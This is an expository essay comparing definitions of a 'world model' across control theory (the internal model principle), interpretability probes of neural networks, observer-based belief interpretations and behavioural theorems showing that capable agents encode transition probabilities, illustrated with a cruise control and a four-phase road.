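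At the same layer, a probe identified the container's contents 83 per cent of the time, and edits to the activations changed the model's answers as expected. The model held the state and used it, but the fitted maps, when combined, did not accurately describe how the state changed. Yang examined only the last token's activations at a few layers, so a better rule might involve several positions or the cache. Yang's test is also stricter than the one on the taxi network. Beckmann and colleagues required only that the pattern for the correct intersection grow most, whereas Yang's maps had to predict all 2,560 activations, including any unrelated to the container.

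## Which systems would the criterion count as having a world model?

The tests on the taxi network and Qwen3-4B concerned the effects of actions, such as driving north or pouring red liquid into a container. An exosystem does not respond to actions, so the cruise control's internal model does not need to predict what opening the throttle will do. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a world model usually predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so that an agent can plan with it. People also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

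### Adding actions to the square

Suppose the world's update is w' = s(w, a), where a is the agent's action. A model has its own states m and its own update M(m, b), where b is an action described in the model's terms. If μ maps world states to model states and ν translates the actions, the extended criterion is

μ(s(w, a)) = M(μ(w), ν(w, a))

for every world state w and every action a. This is Baltieri and colleagues' equation for systems with inputs, with the agent's actions as the inputs. If only one action is possible, it becomes the familiar commuting square for an exosystem. If the world is random, both sides become probabilities, as in a homomorphism between Markov decision processes.

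Suppose a car on the four-phase road can also reverse, which lowers the phase by one. A dial that turns clockwise when the car drives forward and anticlockwise when it reverses meets the criterion. The original dial, which only turns clockwise, meets it only for forward driving. If the car has never reversed, a researcher can't distinguish the two dials from records of its journeys, and so has to test actions that the agent rarely takes.

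The two-state machine alternates between "slope" and "level" whichever way the car moves. It therefore meets the extended criterion, but it cannot help anyone choose between the two actions.

A controller can have an internal model without a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, as the cruise control does. A planner can also have a world model without an internal model. It might simulate the car's response to the throttle perfectly but assume that every road is level. On a hill, it would keep choosing too little throttle and the car would run slow, because the simulator contains the plant but not the exosystem.

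### Maps, orreries and simulators

Jacob Andreas (2024) sorts models by the questions they can help answer. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* illustrates the scheme with the solar system. A *lookup table* holds memorized answers to a fixed set of questions. A *map* of the planets shows which one is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An *orrery*, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. A *simulator* that calculates gravitational forces can also show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier.

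Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe their own definition as a version of Andreas's map. The control-theoretic criterion describes an orrery. When left to run, the dial shows the road's future phases, but it can't show what would happen if the road had five. The extended criterion lies between an orrery and a simulator. It covers changes the agent can make, such as reversing the car, but not changes to the world's laws, unless researchers count those as actions too.

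An orrery is useful only to someone who can read it. Mitchell considers it an open question what acts as the user when the model is inside a brain or a machine. She reports that Andreas advises specifying which questions a model helps answer and how much work the user still has to do. The limits researchers place on probes serve a similar purpose.

### Models as an observer's interpretation

Virgo and colleagues treat a model as part of an observer's description of a system. They prove that every system that regulates successfully can be described as having a model.

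The agent has a state x, which determines its action, and the environment has a state y. At each step, the environment responds to the action with a new state and a sensor reading, and the agent uses the reading to compute its own next state. Nothing is random. An observer chooses a *good set* G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a *good regulator* if G contains a non-empty invariant set R, meaning that a system that starts in R stays in R and so never leaves G.

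The observer can now interpret each agent state as a belief about the environment. In state x, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs must change consistently. The belief ψ(x), the action and the sensor reading together determine which environment states are still possible, and the belief assigned to the agent's next state must include all of them. It may also include others, as if the agent had forgotten something. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs are consistent in this sense if and only if R is invariant. Since R lies inside G, the beliefs also always imply that the agent is succeeding.

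The theorem doesn't require error feedback or detectability, and the agent may sense only part of its environment.

For the four-phase controller, let G contain the pairs with zero error. R is then the same set, and controller state 2 is the belief that the road is in phase 2. Now suppose the observer also accepts errors of one phase in either direction. The controller removes any error in one step, so the system never leaves this larger set, and the observer can use it as R. Controller state 2 now means "phase 1, 2 or 3". If the error signal is 1, the road must be in phase 3 and will move to phase 0. The controller moves to state 0, but that state now means "phase 3, 0 or 1", so it loses some of the information in the signal. This loss comes from the observer's choice of R, since the controller has not changed.

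Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little the theorem requires. It has only one state, so its belief never changes. They call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs narrow as clues come in. They use trivial models to explain artificial-life agents that seem to manage without any model. However, they give no way to measure how trivial a model is, and the contrast does not exclude the input-copying device. The device's state changes with the road, and its joint update is the same as the four-phase controller's, so the same beliefs fit both.

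Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer must choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does so. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

Baltieri and colleagues connect this approach to the internal model principle. They prove that whenever one autonomous system models another in the control-theoretic sense, an observer can interpret the model as updating beliefs. Each belief is the set of world states that a quotient maps to a single model state. To update a belief, the observer applies the world's update to every state in the set, then adds any states that the model cannot distinguish from the results. For the two-state machine, the belief "phase 1 or 3" becomes "phase 2 or 0".

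Such beliefs never overlap, because μ maps each world state to only one model state. Observations never affect them either, because the model runs without input. The controller with the larger good set has overlapping beliefs, and its error signal affects them. An internal model therefore always supports a belief interpretation, but some systems without an internal model support one too.

Neither theorem shows that some part of the system stores these beliefs or uses them to choose actions. The set R describes how the agent and its environment move together, and the agent, like the doorstop, may contribute very little to this joint movement.

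### Models recovered from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the world's actual transition probabilities. They prove that such an estimate can be calculated from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent.

The world has finitely many states, and the agent observes them completely. There are at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal of *depth* n is a sequence of n subgoals, or a choice between sequences of at most n subgoals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

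In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often driving forward takes a car from phase 0 to phase 1. We give the agent a goal that it can meet either by having at most k of 100 attempts succeed or by having more than k succeed, and its first action commits it to one of these. If the true probability is 90 per cent, an ideal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 onwards, so we can infer the probability from the point where it switches.

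If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.9 and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), the limit is 0.6 for goals of depth 2, which is almost useless, but 0.06 for goals of depth 101. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their first action need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if they choose perfectly.

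Few real agents do well on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem does not apply to the cruise control because it only maintains a set speed. The steady hill also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, since no throttle setting takes the car from one slope to another.

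Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that observe only part of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows agents to choose at random and requires them to do well only on average. When part of the world is hidden, Nayebi uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions.

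Suppose an agent sees only the current slope of the four-phase road and bets on whether the next stretch goes downhill. After a level stretch, the road goes downhill in phase 1 but not in phase 3. If the two phases are equally common, an agent without memory will be right half the time, however it bets. Nayebi proves a general version of this. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two histories, but the event it bets on has probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. Averaged over all its bets, the agent's success rate then falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) times the frequency of such cases. For the road, γ is ½ and every case is of this kind, so the fraction is one half. A capable agent must therefore remember enough to distinguish such histories.

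Simple bets reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If there are ten lotteries with evenly spaced odds and the agent always chooses correctly, the estimated probability is typically off by at most 0.05.

These results concern the *policy*, the function from histories and goals to actions, and place few limits on how a system computes it. A huge lookup table could list a good action for every history and goal. Someone could calculate the world's transition probabilities from this table, although no part of it changes as the world does. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Nayebi's theorem does constrain memory, but a complete record of past observations meets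 its requirement because it distinguishes any two histories, even though the record doesn't change the way the world does.

Behaviour also leaves some questions about the world unanswered. In one of Nayebi's examples, a hidden coin toss determines whether the next state is 0 or 1. In one world the action makes no difference, and in another, action 1 reverses the result of the toss. Each action leads to each state half the time in both worlds, so even a perfect model of the probabilities cannot distinguish them. But if action 0 has just led to state 1, action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first world, and to state 0 in the second. A model recovered from bets cannot answer this kind of question, though one of Andreas's simulators might.

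Richens and colleagues see an advantage in working from behaviour because their algorithm needs no training on labelled states. With a probe, which does need it, it may be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. They also warn that evidence from interventions may be circular, because expecting an agent to behave sensibly after someone edits its internal state already assumes that it has a causal model. This seems to be a problem only if researchers assume the sensible behaviour. In the Othello and taxi-ride experiments they measured it, and the edits could have failed to produce it.

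### Six systems and four tests

The table compares six systems. A system has *matching states* if a simple map can read the outside state from its own state during normal operation, and *matching updates* if successive readings follow the outside process's rule. *Running without input* means continuing correctly in an open-loop run, and *predicting actions* means representing what different actions lead to. The lookup table is the one that lists a good action for every history and goal.

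| System | Matching states | Matching updates | Running without input | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control with a running total | Yes, on target | Yes, on target | Yes | No |
| Four-phase controller | Yes, on target | Yes, on target | Yes | The road ignores actions |
| Input-copying device | Yes | Yes | No | The road ignores actions |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | Only if someone calculates them from its choices |
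| Othello network | Yes | Yes, from one reading to the next | Nothing to continue | Yes, for moves in ordinary games |
| Planner with an accurate simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Othello network is the hardest to classify. The board changes only when someone moves, so the network has nothing to continue without input. Successive readings of its internal board fit the extended criterion, but they don't show whether the network updates its previous board or rebuilds the board from the list of moves. A researcher could test this by editing the internal board at one move and checking whether the edit carries over to the next.

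The tests cannot be ranked by difficulty, because the cruise control can run without input but cannot predict the effects of actions, while the Othello network can follow the effects of moves but has nothing it can run without input. Even the planner passes only for the states and actions its simulator includes.

Virgo and colleagues' approach attributes beliefs to the cruise control, the four-phase controller and the input-copying device, since all three regulate successfully. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers none of these, because none of them pursues a variety of goals, but it covers the lookup table and the planner. The lookup table therefore contains a world model by the behavioural definition, and the cruise control does not. The control-theoretic criterion gives the opposite answer for both. A report that a system "has a world model" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the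 test.

### Must an optimizer contain a world model?

A *selection theorem* lets us infer something about a system's internal structure from the behaviour that a designer, a training process or evolution selected it for. Alfred Harwood's *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* examines whether the principle could become a selection theorem showing that an optimizer must contain a world model. Harwood uses "optimization" loosely to mean steering the world from bad states to good ones. He concludes that the principle does not yet support this claim, because its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for optimization.

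One reason is that Wonham's theorem describes the controller only while it is succeeding. A system that steers the world out of bad states presumably has to represent those states too. The theorem also divides states only into good and bad, whereas an optimizer may have to choose between two imperfect ones. It assumes a deterministic world, and a controller that ran by itself would soon lose track of a road that changed at random. The theorem also doesn't require the controller to affect anything, as in the example of the two clocks.

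Harwood also thinks that a change in the world should cause a change in the model. This seems to conflict with the requirement that the controller run by itself when it is on target. The four-phase controller does both at different times, but Wonham's theorem assumes that the controller recovers from errors and implies nothing about its states during the recovery. A theorem about optimizers would have to cover those states.

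A stronger result, of the kind John Wentworth describes in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process as separable parts. The search process would accept any of a wide range of goals and return a plan, and the world model would take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Apart from random noise, each part would exchange information with the rest of the system only in these ways.

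Wentworth does not accept theorems that show only that a system behaves as if it had these parts, and includes the good regulator theorem among them. A result that covers only worlds without hidden states would not be enough either. Richens and colleagues' theorem has both limitations. Nayebi allows hidden states, but treats memory as a single function of the history and does not separate a world model from a search process.

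A reader of Wentworth's essay suggests in a comment that good performance alone may never guarantee that an agent has separate parts for modelling and planning. The reader describes an agent that repeatedly samples possible world models and adjusts its plan slightly for each, giving more weight to models that fit its observations better. This agent should eventually reach the same plan as one that first builds a model and then searches, but it never stores a model of its own. It would generally need more computation, however, and the reader suggests trying to prove that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate. A limit on memory would also help by excluding the lookup table, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the histories it covers.
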